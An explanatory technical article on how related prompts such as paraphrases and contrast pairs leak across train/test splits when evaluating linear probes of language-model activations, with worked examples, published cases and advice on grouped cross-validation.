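# Splitting prompts by scenario and domain when testing probes of language models, and how related prompts inflate probe accuracy

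## What a probe is and what its test accuracy measures

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. If the probe predicts a property well, such as whether a statement is true or whether an answer is deceptive, researchers take this as evidence that the activations contain information about that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 work on word embeddings, in which researchers looked for grammatical or semantic properties. Researchers have since trained probes to detect whether a model represents itself as being under evaluation, whether its next tool call will go wrong, and whether the answer it is working towards will be correct.

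Researchers almost always judge a probe by its accuracy on held-out data. They label a set of prompts, train the probe on some of them and count how often it classifies the rest correctly. Most such sets consist of families of related prompts, such as five wordings of one situation, or a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. If the split ignores these families, prompts from the same family end up in both the training and test data, and the accuracy can then measure how well the probe recognizes the family instead of the property it was trained to detect.

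### How researchers build a probe

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation or, in many papers, the "hidden state". In Belinkov's notation, f_l(x) is the activation that model f computes at layer l for input x, and the probe is a function g that maps f_l(x) to a property z. The probe's score depends on g, f and the labelled dataset used for probing. Belinkov found that researchers had hardly studied the dataset's influence.

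*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of what models retain from their training data, trains probes in a typical way. It makes two labelled examples, called rows, from each question, one with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. It runs each row through the model, records the last token's activation at every layer, and fits a separate classifier for each layer to predict whether the answer is correct.

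The choice of token determines how much of the text an activation can reflect. In these models, an activation depends only on the text up to and including its token, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt but none about the wording of the reply. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies prompts that set a model's values against each other, uses this activation for that reason. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) uses the last prompt token before a tool call begins. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, instead averages over many tokens to predict from the first part of a model's reasoning whether the answer will be right.

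Researchers commonly use one of two methods to turn activations into a classifier. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation h and converts it into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for positive rows and low for negative ones. The difference-of-means method doesn't require this fitting, because w is simply the average activation of the positive rows minus the average activation of the negative rows. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses difference-of-means with activations from testing and deployment contexts. Its six training datasets and 80-layer model yield 480 probes.

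A logistic regression's score on its training rows is almost uninformative. *From Behavior to Mechanism* has 100 rows and 8,192 numbers in each activation, and a probe with that many weights fits the training rows perfectly whether or not the activations hold any signal. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, explains more generally that a model that only repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly but predict nothing useful about unseen data. Researchers therefore hold out some rows as a test set.

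### Scores and folds

Accuracy is the share of test rows that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) includes relying on accuracy in such cases among the problems found across scientific fields. In Kirin's data, when the model had enough room to finish its answers to grade-school maths problems, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct, so a rule that labelled every answer "correct" would have had an accuracy of 94.2%.

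Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class, so the same rule scores 0.5. AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a probe scores a random positive row above a random negative one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the rows, so it needs no threshold for calling a row positive.

With a few hundred rows, the accuracy measured on a single test set depends heavily on which rows happen to be in it. Cross-validation uses every row for testing once. The researcher randomly divides the rows into K equal subsets, called folds, fits the classifier on all folds but one, and tests it on the fold left out. The researcher then repeats this for each fold and averages the errors (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021, *Cross-validation*). With five folds, each fold holds 20% of the rows.

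Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated average is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population than of the error of the particular fitted model. They show the same for a single split into training and test data. A cross-validated accuracy is therefore best read as an estimate of the average accuracy of probes fitted to this many rows, collected in this way, and applied to further rows collected in the same way.

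The analysis assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution. Even then, the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow, because cross-validation uses each row for both training and testing and the errors in different folds are correlated. In one simulation with 90 rows and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Probe datasets also often have far more numbers per activation than rows, and families of related prompts violate the independence assumption.

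### One dataset, several kinds of "new"

Suppose a team wants a probe for harmful requests. It picks 5 domains, which are broad classes of situations that share a subject, a setting or a format. Here the domains are medicine, finance, law, software and household matters. The team writes 20 scenarios in each domain and words each scenario in 5 ways, which makes 100 scenarios and 500 prompts. One scenario might be a bookkeeper who wants help backdating an invoice, and its paraphrases are five ways of asking for that help. Each scenario has one label, which all five paraphrases share. Each prompt is one row of the dataset, and rows made from the same source, like these paraphrases, are called siblings. The model has 32 layers, and the team can train a probe at each layer on 400 rows and test it on the other 100.

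There are several ways to choose the 100.

| Split | Scenarios in the test fold | Test rows with a sibling in training | New at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random row split | about 67 | nearly all | the wording |
| Stratified by scenario | 100 | all | the wording |
| Grouped by scenario | 20 | none | the scenario |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 20, all from one domain | none | the scenario and the domain |

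A random row split ignores which rows share a scenario. Each test row shares its scenario with four other rows, and on average 3.2 of them land in the training data. The chance that all four land in the test fold is about 0.15%. So a probe tested on a sentence about a bookkeeper and an invoice has almost always been trained on other sentences about the same bookkeeper and invoice.

A stratified split gives each fold the same proportions of some attribute. Stratifying by label, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* does, keeps the classes in proportion but does not keep paraphrases of the same scenario in the same fold. Stratifying by scenario would put exactly one paraphrase of every scenario into each of the five folds, which guarantees the overlap that a random split produces by chance.

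A grouped split keeps all siblings together in either the training set or the test set. In Python, scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.GroupKFold* does this. It takes a group name for every row and places each group in the test set exactly once across the folds. In the example, it holds out 20 whole scenarios per fold. The team assigns scenarios to folds without regard to domain, so a typical test fold contains about four scenarios from each domain, and the probe has trained on about sixteen others from that domain. Leave-one-domain-out removes this overlap by training on four domains and testing on the fifth, repeating until each domain has been tested. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) does the same with whole datasets, so the test rows can also differ in source, formatting and labelling rules.

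Each of these divisions of the 500 prompts gives 400 training rows and 100 test rows, and a paper can report the result of any of them as "held-out accuracy", but the results support different claims. A good score on a random row split suggests that the probe works on further rewordings of these hundred scenarios. A good score on a grouped split suggests that it works on further scenarios of the kind that this team writes in these five domains. Holding out a domain tests the probe on a subject absent from its training data, and holding out a dataset tests it on prompts that another team collected for another purpose. The splits also differ in how much evidence they provide. One hundred test rows from 20 scenarios contain only 20 separately chosen labels, so a confidence interval that treats them as 100 independent cases will be too narrow. Kirin has several rows for each question, each with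 a different answer, so it computes confidence intervals by resampling questions.

Published studies often use more than one of these meanings. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in problem solving, keeps all variants of a base problem in one fold. In a separate test, it trains on four types of error and scores the probe on a fifth, and the AUROC stays above 0.91 for each of the five types. A test row can therefore have an unseen problem with a familiar type of error, or an unseen type of error in a familiar problem. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses different tests for the two parts of its data. It holds out one of eight scenario types at a time for its written vignettes, but uses ordinary random folds for the part it calls *Reality*. The resulting balanced accuracies measure different things, and the study's combined plots mix them by pooling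 predictions from both parts.

### Why probe data come in families, and when that is leakage

Families of related prompts arise partly because inventing and labelling a good scenario takes thought, while producing variants of it with a template or a language model's paraphrases takes almost no effort. Translation also produces variants. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* has its scenarios in Chinese and English, and trains separate probes for each language so that a translation of a test scenario cannot appear in the training data.

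Other families are part of the experiment's design. In a contrast pair, two rows match as closely as possible except in the property of interest, so a difference between their activations has few other explanations. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 pairs of prompts to study how a model weighs near rewards against distant ones. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) includes each prompt in both prose and verse. Studies of correctness sample several answers to each question, because a model gets some questions right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Kirin's 680 maths answers come from 170 problems with four answers each. Two answers to one question share its difficulty, so a probe that scores the correct one higher can't be relying only on how hard the question is. In studies of agents,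 a family can be a task with many steps. The tool-error study sorts its records into 96 such groups before assigning them to folds.

Families of related prompts become a problem only when the split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan define data leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. That relationship doesn't exist in the population the researchers make their claim about, so the measured performance is usually too high. Their survey gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. One of the eight types in their taxonomy is non-independence between training and test samples. They cite a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but had images of the same patients in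 its training and test sets, and they describe the same problem with proteins from one family. The random row split of the 500 prompts makes the same error, with scenarios in place of patients and paraphrases in place of images. Kirin calls this error group leakage and reports that it inflated results in an earlier paper and in earlier versions of the same paper.

Under this definition, dependence between training and test data counts as leakage "unless the scientific claim is about a distribution that has the same dependence structure". If the team's probe will only screen rewordings of the hundred scenarios it was trained on, for example because users choose from a fixed menu of requests, a random row split matches the conditions of use and its score is the right one to report. Most claims about probes are broader. A claim that a probe detects harmful requests or deception, for example,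 also covers scenarios that nobody has written yet.

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish leakage from a failure to generalise to another population. If a probe does well on unseen scenarios in five domains and badly in a sixth, its score for the five may still be sound, but it would be a mistake to use that score as evidence about the sixth.

Leakage between siblings usually raises a probe's score, but it can also lower it. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), where the two halves of each pair have opposite labels, accuracy at one layer was 0.244 under a random row split and 0.56 when the split kept both halves on the same side. A split can therefore leak without producing an implausibly high score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) recommends checking directly, by counting the source units with rows on both sides of the split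 and accepting only a count of zero. For the 500 prompts, the count is about 67 scenarios under a random row split and zero under a grouped one.

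## How related prompts carry the answer into the test set

A probe can score close to 100% on held-out rows even when the activations contain no information about the property. If related prompts have opposite labels, the same probe can score 10%. Both results follow from a simple model of what makes up an activation.

### An additive model of an activation

Let a row belong to scenario i and have a label y, which is +1 or −1. The additive model treats the row's activation as a sum of four parts:

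h = m + s_i + y·d + e

The vector m is the mean activation of the whole dataset. The scenario component s_i is the same for every row of scenario i. For the five requests to backdate an invoice, it includes what they share, such as the profession, the document and the kind of favour. The property direction d is the shift due to the property itself, and e is noise that differs from row to row, here mostly due to wording. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017), Saeb, Lonini and colleagues simulated patient data with almost the same sum: a disease effect, a component for each person, and variation among one person's recordings.

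Suppose d is zero, so the activations carry no information about the property. Suppose also that the scenario components are equally long, much longer than the noise, and nearly orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two is close to zero. Near-orthogonality is easy to satisfy when an activation has more dimensions than the dataset has rows. The cosine between two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.01.

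In a difference-of-means probe, subtracting one class average from the other cancels m. With classes of equal size, the resulting w is proportional to the sum of y·(s + e) over the training rows. The probe scores a test row by the dot product of w with that row's activation. Training rows from other scenarios add almost nothing to this product, because their components are nearly orthogonal to s_i. Each sibling in the training data adds its own label times S, the squared length of s_i. So

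score ≈ c · S · (sum of the labels of the siblings in training)

where c is a positive constant. The probe gives a test row whichever label most of its training siblings have. If the row has no siblings in training, or their labels cancel, only noise and small leftover products determine the score, and the prediction is right half the time.

Other linear probes also give a test row the label its training siblings share. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. For a test row with k siblings in training, it gives c = 1 / (kS + N + λ), where N is the squared length of the noise. Logistic regression with a squared penalty multiplies each sibling's label by a positive number and adds the results, so a test row still gets its training siblings' label when they all agree.

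### The numbers for an 80/20 split

Under a random row split with 80% of the rows in training, each sibling of a test row has a probability of about 0.2 of also landing in the test set. In the set of 500 prompts, rows come in groups of five with the same label, so each row has four siblings, and only about 0.16% of test rows (0.2⁴) have none in training. If the probe guesses on those rows and gets all the others right, its expected accuracy is 99.9% even with no signal.

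With same-label pairs, 80% of test rows have their partner in training, and the probe classifies them correctly. It is right by chance on half of the remaining 20%, so its accuracy is 90%. With opposite-label pairs, the probe misclassifies the 80% because it gives each row its partner's label. It is still right on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 10%.

Larger families with equal numbers of both labels also push accuracy below chance. If a scenario has five positive and five negative rows, a positive test row has four positive siblings and five negative ones, so the sum of their labels favors the wrong label.

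| Rows in each scenario | Random row split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Five, all with the same label | 99.9% | 50% |
| Two, with the same label | 90% | 50% |
| Two, with opposite labels | 10% | 50% |
| Four, two of each label | 16% | 50% |
| Ten, five of each label | 26% | 50% |

A grouped split gives 50% accuracy in every case because no test prompt has a related prompt in the training set. When the prompts in a test pair have opposite labels, the probe gives both nearly the same score, so it usually gets one right and the other wrong.

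AUROC exaggerates the effect. It measures how often a positive row scores above a negative one, and that ranking is a guess only when neither row has a partner in training, which happens 4% of the time. Same-label pairs therefore give an AUROC of 0.98 when accuracy is 90%, and opposite-label pairs give an AUROC of 0.02.

Accuracy also depends on the share of rows held out. With K folds, opposite-label pairs give an accuracy of 1/(2K), which is 25% for two folds, 5% for ten, and 0% when each fold is a single row. Adding folds makes the error worse here, although it usually makes cross-validation more reliable. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) shows a similar trend in three synthetic datasets built to mislead classifiers. With 256 folds of one row each, a naive Bayes classifier scored 0% on all three, although training accuracy was above 50% on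 each.

The figures in the table are best read as limits, because real activations depart from these assumptions. Scenarios on the same subject share part of their components, so other medical scenarios also affect the score of a medical test row. If harmful requests are more common among the medical scenarios than among the legal ones, this overlap can raise even a grouped score above 50% when d is zero. Wording may also change an activation more than the scenario does, which weakens the siblings' contribution, and d may be small rather than zero.

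### Split pairs in two probe studies

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* is the clearest published case of opposite-label pairs. In it, Yu-Feng Yen trains probes to detect when a text contradicts what a language model learned in training. The training data come from NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with another name or value of the same type. Each example appears both with and without the conflict. Yen recorded 852 activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt and fitted a logistic regression at each layer.

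A random row split often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data, so the test row was a near-copy of a training row with the opposite label. The accuracy of 0.244 mentioned earlier, which rose to 0.56 when Yen split by example, comes from layer 8. The 0.244 is higher than the additive model's 0.10, as expected if the activations at that layer carry a weak signal and the scenario components overlap. Reversing the probe's predictions would raise the accuracy from 0.244 to 0.756, but only by exploiting the same leak, so the gain would disappear on new questions.

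Kirin's paper *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* contains a second case. Its data are pairs of replies to the same request, and a person preferred one reply in each pair, so the two have opposite labels. In the first version of the paper, a probe that labelled each reply on its own scored 21.75%. The split had treated the two replies as unrelated rows, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in training. A probe that got all of these wrong and guessed on the rest would score 13%. With the data split by pair, the corrected probe labels 54.9% of replies correctly.

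The first version of Kirin presented the below-chance score as a finding. A second probe, trained on the difference between two replies, had scored 84.5%, and the contrast seemed to show that the language model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one. The later version withdraws that evidence because leakage had distorted both scores.

The second probe's siblings also had opposite labels, but its accuracy went up. Each pair supplied the difference between the activations as one row, labelled +1, and the exact negative of that difference as another, labelled −1. The dot product of the two rows is therefore −S instead of S, and multiplying it by the sibling's opposite label gives the correct answer. A sibling's effect on accuracy thus depends on both its label and the sign of the similarity between the two rows. In the corrected evaluation this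 probe scores 61.5%. The split may not account for the whole gap of 23 points, because the two evaluations may also have differed in how they shortened long conversations.

### The XOR discussion

Accuracies below 50% also appeared in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, in data without obvious pairs of this kind. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) tested whether probes can read the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. The data were true and false statements about the locations of cities, and their negations. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest, and trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B with an 80/20 split. The probes could read even arbitrary combinations, such as whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, almost perfectly.

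One possible explanation was that any large network would produce such features by accident. To test this, Marks scrambled the model's weights, which erased what it had learned, and trained the probes again. Some of the new probes scored below 50%. A commenter asked how that could happen, since a probe trained on noise should learn to predict the more common class.

Marks first suggested that the probes had picked up coincidences tied to single words. If statements about India were true more often in the training data, a probe might learn to call statements about India true. But the word "India" had no correlation with truth in the full dataset, so the correlation would have to be reversed in the remaining statements. The commenter objected that this should not matter with a large sample of independent rows. Marks replied that each of the two sets had 1,500 statements and each activation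 had 5,120 numbers. Marks concluded that the training and test rows came from the same distribution but were not independent of each other.

The commenter accepted this explanation and restated it with ten statements about India, five true and five false. If a random split puts more of the true statements in training, more of the false ones remain for the test. This is the same case as the last row of the table above, with the country in place of the scenario. The word "India" only partly determines an activation, so the 26% in that row is a limit, not a prediction for Marks's probes.

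The negations may have added to the effect. A statement and its negation form an opposite-label pair for a probe of truth, since one is true and the other false. Marks trained on 80% of the statements and 80% of the negations. If those two sets were drawn independently, about 80% of the test statements had their negation in the training set.

As a check, Marks built a larger dataset of 10,000 inputs from randomly generated text, and the accuracies far below 50% disappeared. A commenter suggested drawing both the training and test sets from the full data with replacement. That breaks the link between the counts in the two sets, but it lets the same statement appear in both, which inflates accuracy. Holding out whole countries would avoid both problems.

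### Grouped splits that still fall below chance

A grouped split does not guarantee 50% accuracy when there is no signal. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example from brain imaging. A researcher compares conditions A and B in four runs, presenting each condition once per run. To cancel any effect of order, A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the conditions make no difference and the measurement is always 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second. A and B then both average 15, and a conventional test correctly shows no difference.

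We now hold out one run at a time, which is a grouped split with runs as groups. If the test run has A first, the training data contain one run with A first and two with B first. In training, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns to label high values as A. In the test run, A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens for every run, so accuracy is 0%.

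The order of presentation was balanced across the whole dataset but not within the training and test sets. A probe dataset could have the same fault if half of its templates list the harmful option first, the other half list it second, and each fold holds out one template. Görgen and colleagues fix this by holding out two runs together, one with each order, which gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random for each run gives 50% only on average. With four runs, any single experiment gives 0%, 75% or 100%.

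They recommend running the same cross-validation on a variable of the experimental design instead of the measurements. For a probe, a researcher could replace each activation with a code for its scenario, or for the order of the options, and check that the accuracy is 50%. Using a scenario code amounts to setting both d and the noise to zero in the additive model, so under a random row split this check would return roughly the figures in the table.

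### What governs the size of the effect

In the additive model, training prompts from the same scenario as a test prompt affect accuracy only if their labels predict the test prompt's label. If each prompt gets its label independently, they don't, and even a leaking split gives 50% accuracy. A common check, training the probe on random labels, therefore cannot detect this leakage when the labels are assigned row by row. It tests whether a probe can separate any two arbitrary sets of activations. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, ran this check by assigning random labels row by row to 1,000 activations. Mean accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486 for the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53.

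A check for leakage has to shuffle the labels of whole families of related prompts. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did the equivalent with movement recordings, giving all of a child's recordings the same randomly reassigned diagnosis. This removed the link between movement and diagnosis but kept the link between child and label. When the recordings were split at random between training and test sets, the accuracies still centred above 0.5. Classifiers trained to identify the child from each movement were right every time.

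*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* uses this kind of shuffling on data from Parkinson's disease studies, but cautions that it does not directly apply when one person has recordings with different labels. Contrast pairs have the same problem because the two prompts in each pair have opposite labels. One solution would be to randomly swap the two labels within each pair. The labels in each pair would still be opposite, and a probe would then score below 50% if the split leaked.

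The additive model also leaves out a way siblings can help when labels vary within a family. The property may shift activations in a different direction in each scenario, so d becomes d_i. The probe can then learn what a positive row looks like in that scenario from a training sibling with the same label. Saeb and colleagues found a gap of this sort between random and by-person splits in smartphone recordings of 30 people who each performed the same six activities. With data from only two people, the error was 2% when rows were split at random and 27% when the test person was new. Each person had recordings of every activity, so a model could not identify the activity just by recognising the person.

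How much related prompts inflate a probe's accuracy depends partly on how flexible the probe is. Saeb and colleagues also describe four people measured only by walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A classifier that can memorise each speed gets every recording right when the recordings are split at random, although speed is a poor guide to the disease in new people. A linear classifier with one threshold gets at most three of the four people right. A linear probe with thousands of dimensions doesn't have this limitation, because it can use a separate direction for each scenario.

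Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how readily probes memorise. Their control tasks give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For identifying parts of speech, linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

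*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to such a control task is a lookup table, which returns a word's training label if the word appeared in training and the most common label otherwise. The probe in the additive model works in much the same way, with scenarios in place of words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count letters, keeps every word in the test data out of the training data, so a lookup table would perform at chance.

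Regularisation is a less dependable safeguard. In the ridge formula, a larger λ shrinks the score but never changes its sign, so the accuracy stays the same. With real activations, a penalty most strongly suppresses the directions in which activations vary little, so it can help if the details of individual scenarios lie along those directions.

The derivation requires scenario components that barely overlap. If they point in random directions, the other scenarios' combined contribution to a test row's score is about √(G/p) times that of the row's siblings, where G is the number of scenarios and p is the number of dimensions. With 100 scenarios and 8,192 dimensions, the ratio is 0.11, so the siblings contribute about nine times as much as the other scenarios combined. The ratio rises to 1.8 with 32 scenarios and 10 dimensions, and the other scenarios then often obscure the siblings' contribution.

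In a simulation with 10 features, Saeb and colleagues varied the number of people from 4 to 32, with 100 recordings of each. The gap between the two kinds of split narrowed as the number of people grew. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the ratio above does not apply exactly, but they give the same reason, that individuals become harder to tell apart by their features when there are more of them. Adding scenarios to a probe dataset should likewise reduce the leakage, but with thousands of dimensions it would take thousands of scenarios to reduce it much.

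If the property does shift the activations, every training row helps a difference-of-means probe find d, while only the siblings contribute s_i. For an opposite-label pair with one half in training, the score of the other half is proportional to y·(D − S/n), where D and S are the squared lengths of d and s_i, and n is the number of training rows. The probe classifies that other half correctly when D exceeds S/n. With 400 training rows, d needs to be only just over one-twentieth as long as s_i, if the noise and the overlap between scenarios are small.

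When related prompts share a label, the signal and the leak both raise the score, so a high accuracy under a random row split does not show how much each contributes. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features and Its Role in Machine Learning Evaluation Leakage* separates the two for recordings of brain activity from people with and without depression. The study trained a classifier only to recognise individuals, then converted its answers into diagnoses, which reached an AUROC of 1.000. Recognising people was therefore enough to explain the 0.9996 that a diagnostic classifier reached under a random row split. The diagnostic classifier still reached 0.939 when tested on new people, so the recordings also contained a strong signal that carried over to other people.

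The balance between D and S/n can differ between layers of the same language model. In Yen's data, accuracy under a split by example is 0.56 at layer 8 but about 0.88 at the best layer. A row split can push accuracy far below chance at layers where the signal is weak and lower it much less where the signal is strong, which distorts any comparison between layers.

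## Splitting by pair, template and scenario

A description such as "scenario-stratified cross-validation" can mean either that every fold gets an equal share of every scenario, which guarantees overlap between training and test data, or the opposite, that the researcher holds out whole scenarios. Only the second kind of split removes the leakage. For the 500 prompts, with no signal in the activations, the probe in the additive model would score 100% with equal shares, slightly more than under a random row split, and 50% with whole scenarios held out.

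A clear description of a split states which units stay together and which attribute is balanced. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) does this for EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors give in when a student insists on a mistake. The benchmark has 360 misconceptions, 60 in each of six subjects. Each misconception appears in nine dialogues, one for every combination of three levels of student confidence and three kinds of pressure. Kasneci and Kasneci split the data by misconception and stratify by subject, so all nine dialogues about a misconception go to the same side, and each subject contributes 18 misconceptions to the development set and 42 to the test set. They did not train probes, but a probe dataset with scenarios and domains needs the same kind of split.

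### Balancing labels while holding out scenarios

In scikit-learn, StratifiedKFold balances labels across folds and ignores groups. A researcher who passes it scenario names in place of labels gets the leaky split, because it spreads each scenario across the folds. GroupKFold keeps each group in one fold but ignores labels. StratifiedGroupKFold also keeps each group whole and, within that limit, makes the label proportions as similar as possible across folds.

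Balancing labels across folds matters more when rows are grouped, because each group's labels go into a fold together. Suppose 50 of the 100 scenarios are positive and a researcher randomly assigns 20 scenarios to each fold. A fold then has 10 positive scenarios on average, but about one fold in five has 7 or fewer, or 13 or more. If a test fold has 13 positive scenarios, 37 positive and 43 negative ones remain for training, so the more common training label is the less common test label. A probe that always predicted the more common training label would average about 42% accuracy instead of 50%. StratifiedGroupKFold can remove this bias by putting ten scenarios of each label in every fold. Contrast pairs with opposite labels don't need this balancing, because each pair already contains one row of each label.

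StratifiedGroupKFold balances only one attribute. To balance both domain and label, a researcher can give each row a joint class such as "medicine, harmful", split on that class, and train the probe on the original label. With five domains, two labels and ten scenarios in each combination, each of five folds gets two scenarios from every combination.

### Recording provenance and choosing the key

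The team should record where each prompt comes from while writing it. A few extra spreadsheet columns can store the pair, source question, template, scenario, scenario type and language. Anyone who needs this information later would otherwise have to guess it from the text, and a good paraphrase removes many of the clues.

The team then chooses one of these columns as the key, and no training row may have the same key value as a test row. The choice depends on what the result is meant to show.

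| Key | Rows that stay together | New at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Both halves of a contrast pair | The pair |
| Source question | All answers to one question | The question |
| Template | All prompts made from one template | The sentence pattern |
| Scenario | All paraphrases and translations of one situation | The situation |
| Scenario type | All scenarios in one kind of setting | The setting |

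Rios-Sialer and colleagues split by pair. Each pair in their main probing dataset contains a short-term and a long-term answer to the same prompt, such as "firefighting and troubleshooting" and "culture-building" as the focus of an organisation. They trained a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart, using 80% of the 300 pairs for training and the other 60 pairs for testing. At layer 26 of the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the probe classified 99.2% of the test rows correctly. If each pair supplies two rows, it made one error in 120.

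Accuracy on a split by pair is evidence that the probe works on new pairs, but not on new kinds of contrast. The dataset covers ten categories, such as fixing versus building and consuming versus investing, and pairs from the same category can appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting by category would test whether the probe works on a kind of contrast absent from its training data. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also applied the probe to a second dataset, in which the answers name explicit times and the pairs cover 25 other categories. Accuracy stayed above 95%, which is better evidence than the 99.2% that the probe detects a general distinction.

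The right key for the split also depends on what the probe should detect. In EduFrameTrap, all 360 misconceptions share the same fixed lists of templates for the wording of the pressure. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on these dialogues to detect the kind of pressure a student applies. If the researcher holds out misconceptions, the same appeals to authority will appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe could learn those phrases. The researcher needs to split by pressure template instead, although misconception is the right key for a probe that detects false claims.

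*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* splits its prompts more coarsely, by type of scenario. The study trains probes for five factors that affect how people assign responsibility, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm. Its vignettes come from 11 templates that cover eight types of scenario, including traffic accidents, food allergies and military strikes. Three of the templates are set in a company, because the study also varies the relation between the people involved. Holding out only one of these three would leave the other two in training. Splitting by scenario type avoids this, because it holds out all company vignettes together.

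Coarse keys leave few groups, often of very different sizes. Company vignettes account for 1,259 of the 4,776 vignette questions and family vignettes for 114. For each language, the study takes an unweighted average of the eight fold scores, so the family fold counts as much as the company fold, which is eleven times its size. A researcher with so few groups should report the score for every fold, since one unusual setting can move the average.

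The study's use of separate probes for Chinese and English matters mainly for its other data, *Reality*, which it splits at random. For the vignettes, the folds by scenario type would keep translations together anyway, because a scenario has the same type in both languages. Splitting by scenario would let a researcher train one probe on both languages without leakage, with about twice as many training rows. It would also keep together the two questions that *Reality* asks about the same person in each story, one about responsibility and one about blame. If one probe trains on both kinds of question, random folds can put one in training and the other in the test set.

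### Linking rows that share any key

A prompt can share its scenario with some prompts and its template with others. Suppose prompts A and B are paraphrases of one scenario, and prompts B and C come from one template. A and C share neither a scenario nor a template, but putting them on opposite sides of the split would separate B from one of them. All three therefore have to go on the same side.

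The general method treats each row as a point and draws a line between any two rows that share a key. A connected component is a set of points that are joined to each other, directly or through other points, and to nothing else. The split keeps each component whole. The connected_components function in the Python library SciPy finds these sets, and each row's component number replaces the scenario name in StratifiedGroupKFold. If 200 prompts have no template and the column is empty, code can treat "empty" as a template that all 200 share and join them into one component. Giving each of those rows its own placeholder prevents this.

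*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal justification for splitting by component. It deals with biochemical data, where proteins descend from common ancestors and drug molecules are variations on earlier ones. In its model, nature or a researcher first draws several independent structures g₁, …, gₘ, such as protein families, and then draws several observations from each. Observations are independent only if they come from different structures, so a fair test set must come entirely from structures that are absent from the training data. In a probe dataset, each scenario is a structure and its paraphrases are the observations.

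The structures are often unknown. Lavertu and colleagues infer them with a distance function f and a threshold τ, linking rows i and j whenever f(xᵢ, xⱼ) < τ, and treat each connected component as one structure. Two rows can belong to the same structure without being close to each other if a chain of close rows connects them. For example, a paraphrase of a paraphrase may be far from the original prompt but still be connected to it through the first paraphrase.

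### Searching for near-duplicates

Some siblings share no recorded key. Two writers may have the same idea independently, or a language model asked for 100 scenarios may repeat a story with different names. A researcher can look for such cases by turning each text into a vector and computing the cosine similarity of every pair. For 500 prompts this means 124,750 comparisons, which a laptop can do quickly. The researcher then links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold, just like pairs that share a recorded key.

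Researchers commonly make the vectors with TF-IDF or an embedding model. TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts, so it finds prompts with similar wording. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector. It can also find paraphrases that share few words, but it may link prompts that merely share a topic, so its threshold needs more checking by hand. With either method, researchers should first remove any instructions that all prompts share, or every pair will look similar.

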